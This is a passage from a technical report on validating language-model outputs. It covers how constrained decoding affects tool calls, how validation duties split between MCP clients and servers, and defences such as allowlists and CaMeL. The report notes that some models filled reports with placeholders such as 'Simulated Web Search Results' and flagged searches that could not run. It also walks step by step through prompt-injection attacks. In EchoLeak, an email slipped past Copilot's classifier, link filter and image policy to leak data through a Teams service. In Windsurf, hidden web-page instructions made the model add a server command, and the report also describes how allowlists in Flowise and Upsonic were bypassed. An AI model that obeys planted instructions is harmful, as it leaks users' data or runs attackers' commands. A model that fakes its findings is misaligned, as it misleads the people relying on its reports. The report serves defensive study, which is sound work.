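| 4B, English | −8.8 | +59.6 |
| 4B, Korean | +1.5 | +62.7 |

All of these changes are statistically distinguishable from zero except the two small changes in refusals (−0.5 and +1.5). Under the constraint, the models chose the right tool more often, and in most cases they also called a tool more often when they shouldn't have.

The −0.5-point change for the smallest model in Korean combines two large, opposite effects. Stopping after one line lowered the score by 20.0 points, and adding the grammar raised it by 19.5. Most of the largest model's gain in tool choice also came from the shorter answer, with the grammar contributing only 5.9 points in English and 13.5 in Korean. Lee marked any answer that named two or more tools as wrong, which may have penalised long answers.

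Lee also looked at the 698 refusals that were wrong in the one-line condition and right once the grammar applied. In 545 of them, the earlier output had contained no readable answer. The scoring rule had not marked a correct decision wrong in any of the 698. Lee concludes that the grammar made outputs readable without improving the model's judgement.

Refusals fall even though "None" is still available, possibly because models often refuse in a sentence. Suppose a model gives 0.60 to "The", which would open a reply such as "The customer only wants advice, so the answer is None". It gives 0.15 to "None", 0.20 to "refund" and 0.05 to "look up". Without the grammar, it refuses 75% of the time. The grammar blocks "The", and rescaling raises "None" to 0.375 and "refund" to 0.50. The model now refuses 37.5% of the time, and software that always takes the most likely token would request a refund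 every time.

Lee measured this blocked share of probability on each item. In an unplanned analysis, the share made little difference to the loss below about 0.48 but a large difference above it. Lee had predicted that the share would also explain why the results differed between English and Korean, but it did not.

The models were small and all ran on one serving program, and larger ones may be less affected. Every prompt without a suitable tool included two worked examples with the answer "None", so the absolute refusal rates are probably inflated. The comparison between conditions is more reliable because the prompts were identical.

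### How a schema can stop tool calls altogether

Li and colleagues ran into the opposite problem in a business system. Their agent was supposed to look up companies on the web and report its findings as JSON. When the developers enforced a schema for the report, the agent stopped looking anything up.

They reproduced this with seven models, on tasks that needed outside information, such as checking that a company was legitimate. Every model called a tool in every session when tools were available and there was no schema. When a schema was added, the six open-weight models never called a tool, while the seventh model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, kept calling tools as before. Each model had only five rounds per condition, but a fall from 100% to 0% in all six open-weight models is hard to attribute to chance.

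In SGLang, the cause was the grammar that enforced the report's schema. Qwen models begin a tool call with a tag that opens with an angle bracket. The schema was in force from the first token, and the grammar blocked the angle bracket at every position Li and colleagues inspected, so the model could not start a call, however highly it scored that option. Telling the model in the prompt to use a tool made no difference, and neither did an API setting meant to require a tool call. Training on up to 6,000 further examples also failed, because training changes the model's scores and the software overwrites them afterwards.

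The models still had to fill in the report, and some left the important fields empty. One entered "Simulated Web Search Results" as a buyer's background. Others set the `need_search` field to true, although no search could follow. A receiving stage that checked only the schema would have accepted all of these reports.

Li and colleagues also hypothesise that models have learned to prioritise a required format over taking action, but the blocked bracket is enough to explain the missing calls from the Qwen models. They traced that mechanism in one serving program and for one model family's tag, so the cause in the other families is less certain. The same thing happened under vLLM, a second serving program, which they take as evidence that the cause lies in the models. But vLLM can also enforce a schema by blocking tokens, so this result doesn't favour either explanation.

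They fixed this by splitting the work into two passes. The model first uses its tools without a schema, then writes the report from what it found, with the schema applied and the tools removed. Tool use went back to 100% and every report was valid, but this required an extra model call. In this case the developer had to build the fix, because the fault came from combining two features that each worked alone. GPT-5.4-mini's results show that a provider can make the combination work.

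### Whether the prompt or the decoder does the damage

Nguyen and colleagues argue that constrained decoding does no harm at all, provided that the prompt, the expected format and the model's reasoning all stay the same. Their proof is short. Take the one correct answer, and suppose the grammar allows it. At each step, the constraint divides the probability of the correct token by Z, the total for the allowed tokens. Since Z is never more than 1, the division can't lower the probability. Over an answer of n tokens, the chance of producing it becomes:

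constrained probability = original probability / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ)

This is at least as large as the original, and larger if the grammar blocked anything along the way. In tests on open-weight models, constraining only the final answer generally helped. On a task of joining the last letters of four names, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy rose from 60.7% to 66.1%. The most consistent gains came when the schema contained real information about the answer, such as that it must have exactly four letters.

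The proof depends on the grammar allowing the correct answer. It doesn't cover cases where the right choice is to call no tool but the schema lacks that option, or Li and colleagues' agents, whose correct next step was a call they couldn't write. It also assumes that only one form of the answer counts as correct, and that anything the next program can't read is wrong.

That second assumption accounts for much of the apparent conflict with Lee's results on refusals. For the model that refuses in a sentence 60% of the time and with a bare "None" 15% of the time, the constraint cuts correct answers from 75% to 37.5% if both count as refusals, as they did in Lee's scoring. If only the bare "None" counts, the same blocking raises correct answers from 15% to 37.5%.

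Lee's way of counting is safer for a pipeline that spends money. A payment program will probably report an error and pay nothing if it receives a sentence where it expected a tool's name, but it will issue a refund if it receives a valid request for one.

*The Format Tax* examines a different kind of loss, the drop in accuracy when models are asked for formatted answers. Lee and colleagues gave ten models problems in mathematics, science and logic, and compared free answers with answers in JSON and three other formats. On the six open-weight models, asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. There was a statistically significant change in 39 combinations of model, task and format, and in 36 of these the change was already present when the prompt asked for the format without enforcing it. Lee and colleagues think that a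 request for a format leads models to cut short or redirect their written reasoning. Most of the formatted answers were shorter than the free ones.

This fits the proof, which holds the reasoning fixed. It also suggests a remedy close to the two passes that Li and colleagues used. When the models answered freely first and put the answer into the required format in a second call, accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened significantly in two. Three of the four closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano, lost little or nothing when asked for a format, so the loss isn't inevitable. Enforcement could still fail badly with an unusual format. When the software forced GPT-5.4-nano to write XML, its score on mathematics fell by 59 points, and some of its answers were placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints."

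Lee and colleagues say their results should not be extended to function calling, where a constraint affects which answers are possible as well as their format. *Repair, Not Improvement* studies that case, so the two papers don't contradict each other.

Verma's results contradict *The Format Tax*. Verma gave three open-weight models 200 school mathematics problems and measured the effects of asking for JSON and enforcing it separately. Asking for JSON slightly improved two models' scores and lowered the third's by 3.4 points. Enforcing it lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 1.2 points, gpt-oss-20b's by 4.4 and Llama-3.1-8B's by 25.3. These measurements are easy to get wrong. Verma's first run showed a spurious loss of about 27 points because Qwen3-8B was in its thinking mode and ran out of tokens before it reached an answer. The published figures come from a run with that mode off.

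Part of this disagreement comes from averaging. In Lee and colleagues' results for JSON on competition mathematics, enforcement lowered the scores of four of the six open-weight models by a further 3.5 to 10.9 points, well above the study's overall average of 1.6. Verma's largest loss came from a model that Lee and colleagues didn't test. The schemas may have differed too. If a schema has no field for working, enforcing it stops the model from writing out reasoning that it could still have put around the JSON if the format were only requested. The proof would then not apply, because enforcement would have changed the reasoning.

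Ray's calendar entries are harder to explain. Every entry was valid before enforcement, so there should have been no invalid tokens to block, and something else in the set-up must have changed the durations. The serving software may have accepted fewer strings than the schema allowed, for instance by requiring the fields in one order, and so pushed the model away from its usual way of writing them. Ray did find that the accuracy of one model, SmolLM2, depended on which of two programs enforced the same schema. Ray and Verma both advise developers to measure accuracy with and without enforcement on the exact model and software they plan to use.

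Most of the studies that tried letting models reason first and meet the constraint only at the end found that the models did better. A developer who does this adds a step in which a model copies an answer from free text into fields. The models tested by Singh and colleagues produced valid records with wrong values on a similar task, so the payment program still has to compare the amount with the order.

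## Model Context Protocol: validation duties divided between client and server

In the refund example, a separate payment company may run the shop's payment program. The shop's developer then can't add a check there, and the payment company can't see how the shop's model arrived at a request. They need an interface that each can build to separately, and an agreement about who checks what. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for such interfaces. Anthropic released it in November 2024, OpenAI adopted it in March 2025, and Anthropic gave it to the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, in December 2025.

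### One tool call from start to finish

An MCP server offers tools, and an MCP client uses them on a model's behalf. The client is part of an AI application, such as a chatbot or a coding assistant. According to AAIF, a Linux Foundation project, MCP is meant to replace custom-built connections to each tool with one shared contract.

Suppose the payment company runs an MCP server with a tool that looks up what a customer paid. The tool's definition contains one schema for the arguments and another for the result:

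```json
{
  "name": "get_charge",
  "description": "Find the original payment for an order",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "order": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["order"]
  },
  "outputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "amount": { "type": "number" },
      "currency": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["amount", "currency"]
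  }
}
```

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers tool calls, sets out the sequence:

1. The client asks the server which tools it has, and the server returns their definitions.
2. The model chooses `get_charge` and writes a tool call with the order number 4417.
3. The client sends the tool's name and arguments to the server.
4. The server checks the arguments, finds the payment and returns an amount of 90 and the currency GBP.
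5. The client compares the result with the output schema and passes it to the model.

The server can report a faulty tool call in two ways. For an unknown tool or a malformed request, it returns a protocol error, which the model probably can't fix. For a bad value, such as a departure date in the past, it returns a result marked as an error, with an explanation. The client should pass that explanation to the model so that the model can try again. A check in the receiving stage can therefore lead the generating stage to correct its output.

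The server's own code produces the result, so the output schema doesn't involve constrained decoding. Like any schema, it can't show that the values are right.

The release of 28 July 2026 made the schemas more expressive. For example, a tool can now require an account number only when the customer wants a bank transfer. But a client receives its schemas from the server, so a more expressive schema language gives a hostile server more ways to cause trouble. The Model Context Protocol maintainers therefore prohibit software from automatically following a schema's references to outside addresses. They also advise limits on how deeply schemas can nest and how long validation can take.

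### What servers MUST do and clients SHOULD do

The July release divides the security duties as follows, and the Model Context Protocol draft for the next version keeps the same division.

| | Servers MUST | Clients SHOULD |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Validate all of them | Show them to the user before sending them |
| Permission | Implement proper access controls | Ask the user to confirm sensitive operations |
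| Results | Sanitise them, and match the output schema if there is one | Validate them before passing them to the model |
| Running the service | Limit how often tools run | Set time limits and keep logs |

By convention in internet standards, MUST marks an absolute requirement, and SHOULD marks a recommendation that a developer may set aside for a good reason after weighing the consequences. A server therefore has to check the arguments it receives to conform to MCP, but a client can conform even if it passes every result straight to its model and never asks the user anything.

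The server's developer can't assume that the client has checked anything. This fits the end-to-end argument, since the server is the stage that acts. There are also reasons to require less checking of clients. A program that runs overnight has no user to ask, and because output schemas are optional, a client may have nothing to validate a result against.

The division works less well when the server is malicious, because it will ignore its duty to sanitise results. Only the client can then check them, and its duty to do so is weaker than the server's. The specification is stricter about annotations, which describe how a server's tools behave. Clients MUST treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. There is no equivalent MUST for results, although a result can carry a prompt injection into the model.

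Even a non-malicious server can't sanitise its results completely. The right encoding depends on where the text is going, which is information the server doesn't have. If the text is going to a model, no encoding will reliably stop a prompt injection.

User confirmation also depends on the client, because only the client can show the user a question. Under the July release, a server can pause a call to request an answer, such as whether to delete three files, and the client then repeats the call with the answer included. But the server can't verify whether a person gave that answer or the client filled it in.

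A MUST doesn't ensure that developers do the work, either. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a researcher found server-side request forgery in MCP servers from Google, JPMorgan, the software company Weaviate, the French government's digital agency and an Indonesian city. This weakness lets an attacker make a server send requests to addresses the attacker chooses. It usually arises because the server didn't check an address in its input, which the first MUST in the table requires it to do.

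### Identifiers that pass through the model

Some tasks take several calls. A shopping tool, for instance, has to keep track of which basket a customer is filling. Until July 2026, MCP servers that worked over a network could use a session identifier, which the client's software attached to each request without involving the model. That month's protocol release removed sessions so that any copy of a server can handle any request. A server that needs to keep information between calls now returns an identifier, called a handle, and the model includes it as an ordinary argument in later calls.

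The maintainers say using handles is often more powerful than using a session, because a model can combine handles from different tools and pass them from one step to the next. But the handles also become part of the model's output. The model may copy the wrong one, or a planted instruction may supply one that belongs to someone else.

Under the specification's guidance, a handle on a server that identifies its callers is "a name, not a capability", so the server should check on every call whether the caller may use it. The capabilities Hardy proposed did carry permission, but they depended on an operating system that stopped programs from inventing their own. A handle is just text, which anyone can type and a model may repeat in a reply. If a server doesn't identify its callers, anyone who has a handle can use it, so the guidance recommends making handles hard to guess and limiting their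 lifetime.

This guidance is advisory and carries neither a MUST nor a SHOULD, although it would be hard to argue that a server that ignored it had proper access controls. The check establishes what the caller may do, but not who wanted it done. If the shop's assistant logs in with an account that covers every customer, a hidden line in the kettle email could name another customer's refund case, and the server would accept it. The PocketOS case, discussed later, also involves a service that acted on a valid credential.

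Kale (2026) argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that the release moved enforcement from the protocol to individual services and their developers, and that security tools that monitor the network can't detect the resulting weaknesses. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* describes the same shift.

The release requires each request to state its method and the tool's name in a header, so a gateway can filter requests without reading their full contents. Servers reject any request whose header doesn't match its contents. Otherwise, a gateway could approve a request labeled as a lookup and the server could then carry out a refund.

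### The dispute over commands that start local servers

A client can also start an MCP server on its own machine and exchange text with it through standard input and output, a method called stdio. A configuration specifies a command and its arguments, and the client's MCP library has the operating system run that command.

In April 2026, four researchers at OX Security, which sells software security products, reported that the official libraries run whatever command the configuration contains. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* calls this a critical vulnerability in MCP's design. If the command doesn't start an MCP server, the library returns an error instead of connecting, but by then the command has run.

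This is harmless when the owner of the machine wrote the configuration. It becomes dangerous when an application lets somebody else write it, and OX found more than ten high-severity or critical vulnerabilities of this kind in products built on the libraries. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* describes several ways in:

- LangFlow, a tool for building AI workflows, had a configuration page where users could enter a command. Anyone who could reach the site could obtain a login token for it.
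- DocsGPT and LettaAI offered only network connections on their web pages. Their servers still accepted a local command if someone altered the request on its way from the browser.
- Upsonic and Flowise had allowlists that permitted only a few programs, such as `python` and `npx`. OX got past them by giving a permitted program an argument that made it run something else.
- Windsurf, a coding tool, let its model change the configuration without asking the user.

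The DocsGPT and LettaAI flaws resulted from relying on a web form as a check. The form limited what an ordinary user could choose, but the receiving stage did not enforce that limit.

OX says it ran commands on six live services with paying customers. Its estimates of the wider exposure are much less certain. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post whose author promotes a rival tool, breaks down most of the 150 million downloads: 73 million for MCP's Python library, 57 million for LiteLLM and 22 million for FastMCP. Downloads are not users, and one installation can count toward more than one of these totals. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* explains that OX extrapolated the 200,000 from about 7,000 servers it found on public addresses with stdio active. An attacker would also need a way to change a server's configuration to exploit it.

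### How a file edit became a command in Windsurf

Coding assistants read web pages and edit files, and many keep their list of MCP servers in a configuration file on the developer's machine. bdtechtalks' *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)* explains how an attacker could exploit this in Windsurf. When a developer visited a web page containing hidden instructions, the assistant's model read and followed them, proposing an edit to the configuration file that added a new server and a command to start it. Windsurf saved the edit and immediately ran the command without asking the developer for approval.

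The stage that edited files processed the change as a few lines of valid text. The stage that started servers then treated any entry in the file as the developer's own choice. LangChain's loader had the same flaw in how it handled its `lc` marker.

Other coding tools, including Cursor, Claude Code and Gemini-CLI, required at least one action from the user first, so their developers did not count the problem as a vulnerability. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector* quotes a similar statement from Anthropic to OX, which said that the user can approve or deny the change to the file.

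Approval is a useful check only if users can tell what they are approving. Someone who sees a request to update a settings file may not realise that accepting it will run a program. OX Security's *The MCP Supply Chain Risk* credits GitHub Copilot with showing an explicit warning.

### Whether the library should check the command

According to OX, Anthropic called the behaviour expected, described the design as a secure default and said that developers were responsible for sanitising input. VentureBeat notes that the only word on record from Anthropic itself is "expected", and that the company did not respond to its request for comment. LangChain told OX that application authors are responsible for validating untrusted input, and the developers of FastMCP said that stdio starts programs by design.

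The case for leaving the libraries unchanged begins with the purpose of stdio, which is to start local programs. Any program can be an MCP server, including a script that a developer just wrote. The library receives a command as text, without any information about whether the machine's owner typed it, a stranger entered it in a web form or a model copied it from a web page. The application has that information or can get it, so by the end-to-end argument the application should do the check.

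On this view, whoever can write to the configuration already has authority to run commands on the machine. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* similarly explains that a malicious local server can already run code because the client started it, and that stdio "is not a sandbox". Anyone who runs local servers with reduced privileges has to enforce the isolation themselves. Programming languages also have functions that start any program they are given, which developers don't usually regard as vulnerabilities.

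OX argues that "developers are not security engineers" and can't all be expected to find and fix the same problem independently. A library's default applies to every project that uses it, including those whose developers never realised that the configuration needed a check. If 200 projects each had to write their own check and 95% got it right, 10 would still be open to attack, and each new project would add to the risk.

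The Hacker News (2026) lists five earlier vulnerabilities with the same cause, which is good evidence that the mistake recurs. Other researchers had reported them separately, in products including Cursor and LibreChat. Carter Rees, an AI executive at the company Reputation, told VentureBeat that when so many independent projects fail in the same way, the failure is no longer a developer mistake, and that "guidance is not an architectural control".

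Flowise complicates both arguments. flyingpenguin calls it the most important case because its developers did filter the input, as Anthropic says developers should, and OX still bypassed the filter. This shows that the check is hard to write. But an allowlist of program names inside the official libraries could easily have had the same gap, because programs such as `python` and `npx`, which start many legitimate servers, can also run almost anything else.

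### The proposed fixes and what has changed

OX proposed four changes, and by its account Anthropic declined to alter the design.

| Proposal | What it would do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Manifest-only execution | Applications start servers by name from a fixed list and never run a command from user input | Users of coding tools want to add their own servers, and a model that can edit the list can still add a command |
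| Command allowlist | The libraries block high-risk programs by default | Permitted programs can start others, as with Flowise and Upsonic |
| Opt-in flag | Developers must turn on a mode labelled as dangerous before using arguments that can change | A coding tool might have to turn it on for all its users |
| Marketplace verification | Publishers of MCP servers supply a signed security manifest | A signature identifies the publisher but doesn't show that the server is safe |

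VentureBeat gives the strongest technical reply, which is that restricting what stdio can start would either break it, since its purpose is to start arbitrary programs, or move the attack into the programs still permitted. This is a convincing objection to the allowlist but a weaker one to the opt-in flag. Moshe Siman Tov Bustan, who leads OX's research team, told bdtechtalks that the libraries could block arbitrary commands unless a developer passed a flag whose name made the danger plain. The library would then not have to judge any command, and the developer, who knows where the command comes from, would have to choose deliberately to allow it.

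The flag would break existing applications until someone updated them. It would probably have helped most with products like LangFlow, whose developers might have reconsidered turning on a dangerous mode behind a public web page. It would have done little for Windsurf, which needs to start servers that its users choose. The remedy in that case is for the coding tool to show the command and wait for approval. Library maintainers have accepted this kind of work before, as NumExpr's maintainer did with his filter.

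The fourth proposal addresses a different weakness, which is that directories list servers without vetting them. OX submitted a harmless test server to 11 online directories, and nine published it without a security review. OX later examined more than 15,000 public servers. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) reports that OX again found no vetting by the marketplaces, and that some of the listed servers were on expired domains. Muncaster (2026) also covers this study in *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn*.

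The official response has mostly been documentation. Anthropic updated its security policy nine days after OX first contacted it in January, advising developers to use stdio adapters with caution. The researchers said this "didn't fix anything", while Rees called it a meaningful step. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* for the July release lists no change to how clients start local servers.

The Model Context Protocol project now has a Security Interest Group. According to its page, the group's scope includes isolating local servers, helping clients verify the programs they start and coordinating security defaults across the official libraries. The group vets proposals and passes them to the teams that own each part of the protocol, so any new default would have to come from those teams.

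By 1 May, LiteLLM, DocsGPT, Flowise and Bisheng had released fixes for the problem, while VentureBeat could not confirm one for Windsurf. Upsonic added a warning. Each change protects only one product, and a developer who builds a new application on the libraries still starts with the original default.

Researchers have kept finding other flaws in MCP software. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reports that the security company Alt Security found dozens of flaws and bypassed security checks in software from Amazon Web Services. Developers had released fixes for the five flaws Alt Security made public, but many of the others still had no fix in late November.

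## EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot: filters at several stages and an allowlist at the last

The attacks on MCP clients ended with a program running a command, but EchoLeak only required a browser to load an image. Microsoft 365 Copilot is the AI assistant in Outlook, Word, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that a stranger could email an employee and get Copilot to send the employer's private data to the stranger's server. The employee only had to ask Copilot an ordinary work question, without clicking anything. Aim named the flaw EchoLeak, and Microsoft published it on 11 June 2025 as CVE-2025-32711.

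Aim's cofounder, Adir Gruss, says in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) that Microsoft "tried to block it in multiple paths across the chain". *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), the finders' own account, goes through the protections one at a time.

### From the inbox to the browser

Suppose an employee of the kettle shop asks Copilot when a supplier's contract ends, and a stranger's email is already in her inbox.

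Before any email reached Copilot's model, a classifier checked it for prompt injection. The check worked only if instructions meant for an AI system looked different from instructions meant for a person. Aim worded its email as a request to the employee, and the classifier let it through. Ravia blames a shortage of training data, since injections can be about any subject and in any tone or language. The email was plain text with no malware attached, so it contained nothing that ordinary mail security would obviously block.

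The next stage was retrieval, in which Copilot searches the user's mailbox, files and chats for material relevant to a question and adds it to the model's prompt. It retrieves only what the user has permission to read, which Microsoft describes in its documentation as a limit on the damage an injection can do. But this permission check does not depend on who wrote the document. The employee was allowed to read the stranger's email, so Copilot could put it in the same prompt as the supplier's contract. That is safe only if the classifier has already caught every injection. Aim's email also covered many workplace topics, so Copilot would retrieve it for many different questions.

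The model then wrote an answer that, as the email instructed, included a web address containing the most sensitive information from its prompt. Copilot normally names its sources, which might have alerted the employee, but the email also contained an instruction not to mention it, and the model left it out. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that untrusted text directs the model to trusted data without the user's consent. It is another case of Hardy's confused deputy.

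Copilot removed links to outside websites from the model's answers because a web address can carry data out. The answers were in Markdown, a notation for formatting plain text that has several ways to write the same link. Copilot's filter recognised only the usual way, but the page that displayed the answer recognised others too, so a link written in one of those forms passed the filter and still worked. The same gap was worse for images, because a browser loads them without a click.

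The last protection was the page's content security policy, which OWASP recommends as a defense against improper output handling. It allowed the browser to load images from a list of about 30 domains, most of them clearly Microsoft's, and 11 entries covered every subdomain of the domain they named. The browser therefore blocked direct requests to Aim's server. But one permitted domain belonged to Teams, and a service there would fetch content from any address supplied in a request. The browser sent the Teams service a request containing the data and the address of Aim's server, and Microsoft's server then passed the data on to Aim's. A content security policy restricts only the browser's requests, so it could not block the one from Microsoft's server.

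The retrieval check and the browser's policy both worked as specified. The data leaked because no stage compared a request's contents with its final recipient.

### The repair and the question of harm

Microsoft first attempted a fix in April 2025 and found further problems in May, according to Gruss. It completed the repair on its own servers that month, so customers had nothing to install. Gruss thought five months was a long time to fix a flaw like this. He attributed the delay partly to the flaw's novelty and partly to the time needed to involve the right teams at Microsoft.

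Microsoft told Fortune that it had updated its products and was adding further layers of defence, but did not list the changes. Reddy and Gujral (2025), relying only on public information, say in *EchoLeak* that Copilot now strips embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from incoming external content, and that Microsoft reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of external communications.

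Microsoft told Fortune that its customers were unaffected, and Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed this and that Aim knew of no victims. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the public record, shows that the US cybersecurity agency CISA also listed no exploitation. Nobody has reported a case that contradicts these accounts, but outsiders can't easily confirm them because the attack was designed to be invisible to the user and Microsoft ran the servers that would have forwarded the data.

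The record also shows that Microsoft classified the flaw as a failure to neutralise special elements in output that a downstream component uses. That classification fits the link filter and the display page better than it fits retrieval. Microsoft scored the severity at 9.3 and NVD scored it at 7.5. The scores differ mainly because Microsoft counted harm beyond Copilot's own security boundary.

Willison (2025) says that similar attacks had already appeared in a dozen products. Each combined private data, text from an outsider and a way to send data out. Aim claims that EchoLeak was new because it required no specific action from the user and put no strong limits on which data it could take.

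### When the filter and the interpreter disagree

Copilot's link filter had the right rule but interpreted the text differently from the page that displayed it. SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026) reports that Adversa AI found a similar mismatch between the agents' command filters and the shell, which interprets and runs the commands.

One remedy is to check the output after the display software has converted it into links and images, but before the browser acts on them. The filter then doesn't have to predict how another program will interpret the text. Another remedy, suggested by Reddy and Gujral, is to accept only a small, safe subset of Markdown and discard the rest. This makes answers less formatted, but a link written in an unfamiliar way fails to display instead of getting past the filter.

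The timing of the check also matters. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a later attack on Copilot's enterprise search, which began when a user clicked a link containing an attacker's instructions. Copilot converted any page code in a finished answer into harmless text. But the browser displayed the answer while the model was still writing it, so it could send a request for an image before the conversion took place.

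### What an allowlist depends on

An allowlist at a receiving stage is simple to run because the software only compares one part of a request with the list. It doesn't need to recognise attacks, so nobody has to collect examples of them, and an attacker can't add a domain to the list by rewording an email.

An allowlist is safe only if every request it permits has an acceptable effect. Copilot's policy compared the domain in each request with its list, but a domain name identifies who controls the domain, not what the services there do. A large company may run thousands of services under a single domain, built by teams unaware of the page that relies on that domain. Some domains also host other people's material. SharePoint, whose domain was also on Copilot's list, lets customers create their own sites under that domain. Aim found a forwarding service there before it found the one in Teams,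 but the SharePoint service worked only if the employee accepted an invitation.

SearchLeak used the same weakness a year later. Bing was on the allowlist, and its image search would fetch a picture from an address supplied in the request. Aim's published copy of the list already included Bing's domain in 2025. Microsoft (2025) had said that it looks for variants of reported flaws as well as fixing the specific problem, but its search for variants evidently missed or did not cover this one. Microsoft has since fixed SearchLeak too. Varonis advises companies to review their allowlists for any domain that fetches addresses supplied by users.

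Google says its Gemini assistant doesn't display images from external addresses, so EchoLeak's zero-click route doesn't apply to it. Blocking all external images means Google doesn't need to know what any outside service does, but users lose the images. Ordinary links still need a check, so Google uses a service that detects suspicious addresses.

### Destinations, commands and argument values

An allowlist can name destinations, commands or the values of a command's arguments. For each kind, whoever writes the list must know something different about what a permitted request will do. The shop could use any of the three for its refunds.

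| What the list names | Example | What its author must know |
|---|---|---|
| Destinations | The payment company's domain | What every service there does with any request, including services added later |
| Commands | `refund` | Everything the command can do with any arguments |
| Argument values | `refund`, in pounds, to the original card | What this command does with these values |

If the allowlist names only the domain, a model that should request a refund could instead order a payout to a new account, provided the payment company offers both at that domain. Listing the `refund` command prevents this but still allows any amount to any card. The allowlists in Flowise and Upsonic had this weakness, which is how OX Security got past them. Once the list also fixes the currency and the card, the shop's developer can test every permitted combination. The amount varies by order, so the developer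 has to compare it with the sales records instead of a fixed list.

Narrower lists take more work to maintain and block more legitimate requests. They also can't cover free text, such as a note to the customer.

In a web request, the part of the address after the domain works like an argument. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that websites commonly log the full addresses people request, so an address can send data to a site as well as identify it. OpenAI built a check called Safe Url to detect when a request would send information from a conversation to a third party. It then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request. This is much closer to the check that Copilot's stages lacked.

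Permitting only exact addresses would also have stopped EchoLeak's image request, but an attacker may still learn a little from which permitted address the agent visits. If the attacker can observe visits to 16 addresses, each visit reveals up to 4 bits (log₂ 16). A six-digit security code contains about 20 bits, so leaking it takes at least five visits. If the allowlist instead permitted any address on a domain, a single request could leak the code and the email around it.

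Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* suggests narrowing this gap by stopping an agent from visiting the same address repeatedly in one session. It also warns that some OpenAI developers may not know about the company's check and so may not use it. An exact list must also be one that the attacker can't change. Willison, in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, reports that Ayush Paul found a hole in Claude's web fetch tool, whose protection depended on what could add addresses to the permitted set.

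### Whether several imperfect filters are enough

Microsoft generally counters prompt injection with defence in depth, using several protections so that one can stop what another misses. In July 2025, a month after EchoLeak became public, Microsoft said that it doesn't rely on blocking every injection and tries to design systems in which a successful one does no harm. It distinguishes probabilistic defences, such as classifiers, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail.

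Microsoft prefers deterministic defences where they are possible, but their guarantees can be narrow. Copilot's deterministic domain allowlist reliably stopped the browser from loading an image from an unlisted domain, but the data still reached such a domain.

EchoLeak provides some evidence that layered protections help. Aim needed about three months to work out how Copilot functioned, and it had to find another weakness to get past each protection. Without the browser's policy, an image pointing straight at Aim's server would have been enough to leak data. Cruder attacks would probably have failed earlier. Layers also give the defender several places to break an attack. Varonis says SearchLeak depended on all three weaknesses it exploited, so fixing any one would have stopped it.

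Adding protections helps less when they fail for the same reason. Copilot's link and image filters both overlooked the same forms of Markdown, so one discovery defeated both. The classifier and the browser's policy were more useful additions because one depended on the wording of an email and the other on the domain of a request.

An attacker who can test each filter separately also has a large advantage. Suppose there are four filters and a random attempt has a 1% chance of passing each one, independently of the others. If the attacker learns only whether the whole attack worked, success takes 100 million attempts on average (100⁴). If the attacker can see how far each attempt got and keep whatever worked, it takes about 400, or 100 per filter. Aim's process was closer to the second case. Aim first got a link past the filter, then an image, then found the SharePoint route and finally the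 one in Teams. Miss rates measured on a fixed set of attacks therefore overstate how well layers protect against a patient attacker.

People may also weaken or skip one check because they know about another, as the programmers at M.I.T. did. A broad list of image domains might seem acceptable to someone who believes the link filter has removed every outside address, although there is no public evidence that anyone at Microsoft reasoned this way. A developer can guard against this by testing each stage as if all the earlier ones had failed. For Copilot's display page, a tester would start with an answer written entirely by an attacker and look for any request that carried private data outside the company.

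Human approval can be another layer, but only for actions that designers recognise as risky. Microsoft requires a user to initiate or approve actions that could send content out, such as emailing. Loading an image also sends out a request, but images loaded automatically when an answer was displayed.

More layers also have drawbacks. Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* lists complexity, delay and the blocking of legitimate actions. If four filters each independently block 1% of legitimate requests, together they block about 3.9%. The filters also need continual upkeep, and Google says a company can't solve prompt injection once and move on.

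Reddy and Gujral also recommend combining layers, but they are inconsistent about which ones would have stopped EchoLeak. They write that the attack fails by design if Copilot never uses email from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects. Yet in a table they call theoretical, they mark defaulting to internal sources only as failing to stop the zero-click leak. The first claim is more convincing, since an email that never enters the prompt can't instruct the model. But the kettle shop's customers are nearly all unknown senders, and its staff may need Copilot to compare a customer's complaint with internal records. The shop would need to let the model read both while using the origin of the data to limit what happens next.

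## CaMeL: rules applied at the tool call according to where the data came from

An allowlist of domains like Copilot's would not stop the refund to a stranger's account that the kettle email secretly requests, because the refund would go through the payment company's usual domain. A blocklist would help only if it already included that account. The account is wrong because its number came from a stranger's email, and the payment stage can't detect that unless the pipeline has recorded the number's source.

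CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", records the source of every value an AI agent handles and checks that record before each tool call. Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind described the design in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*.

### The dual-model pattern and its gap

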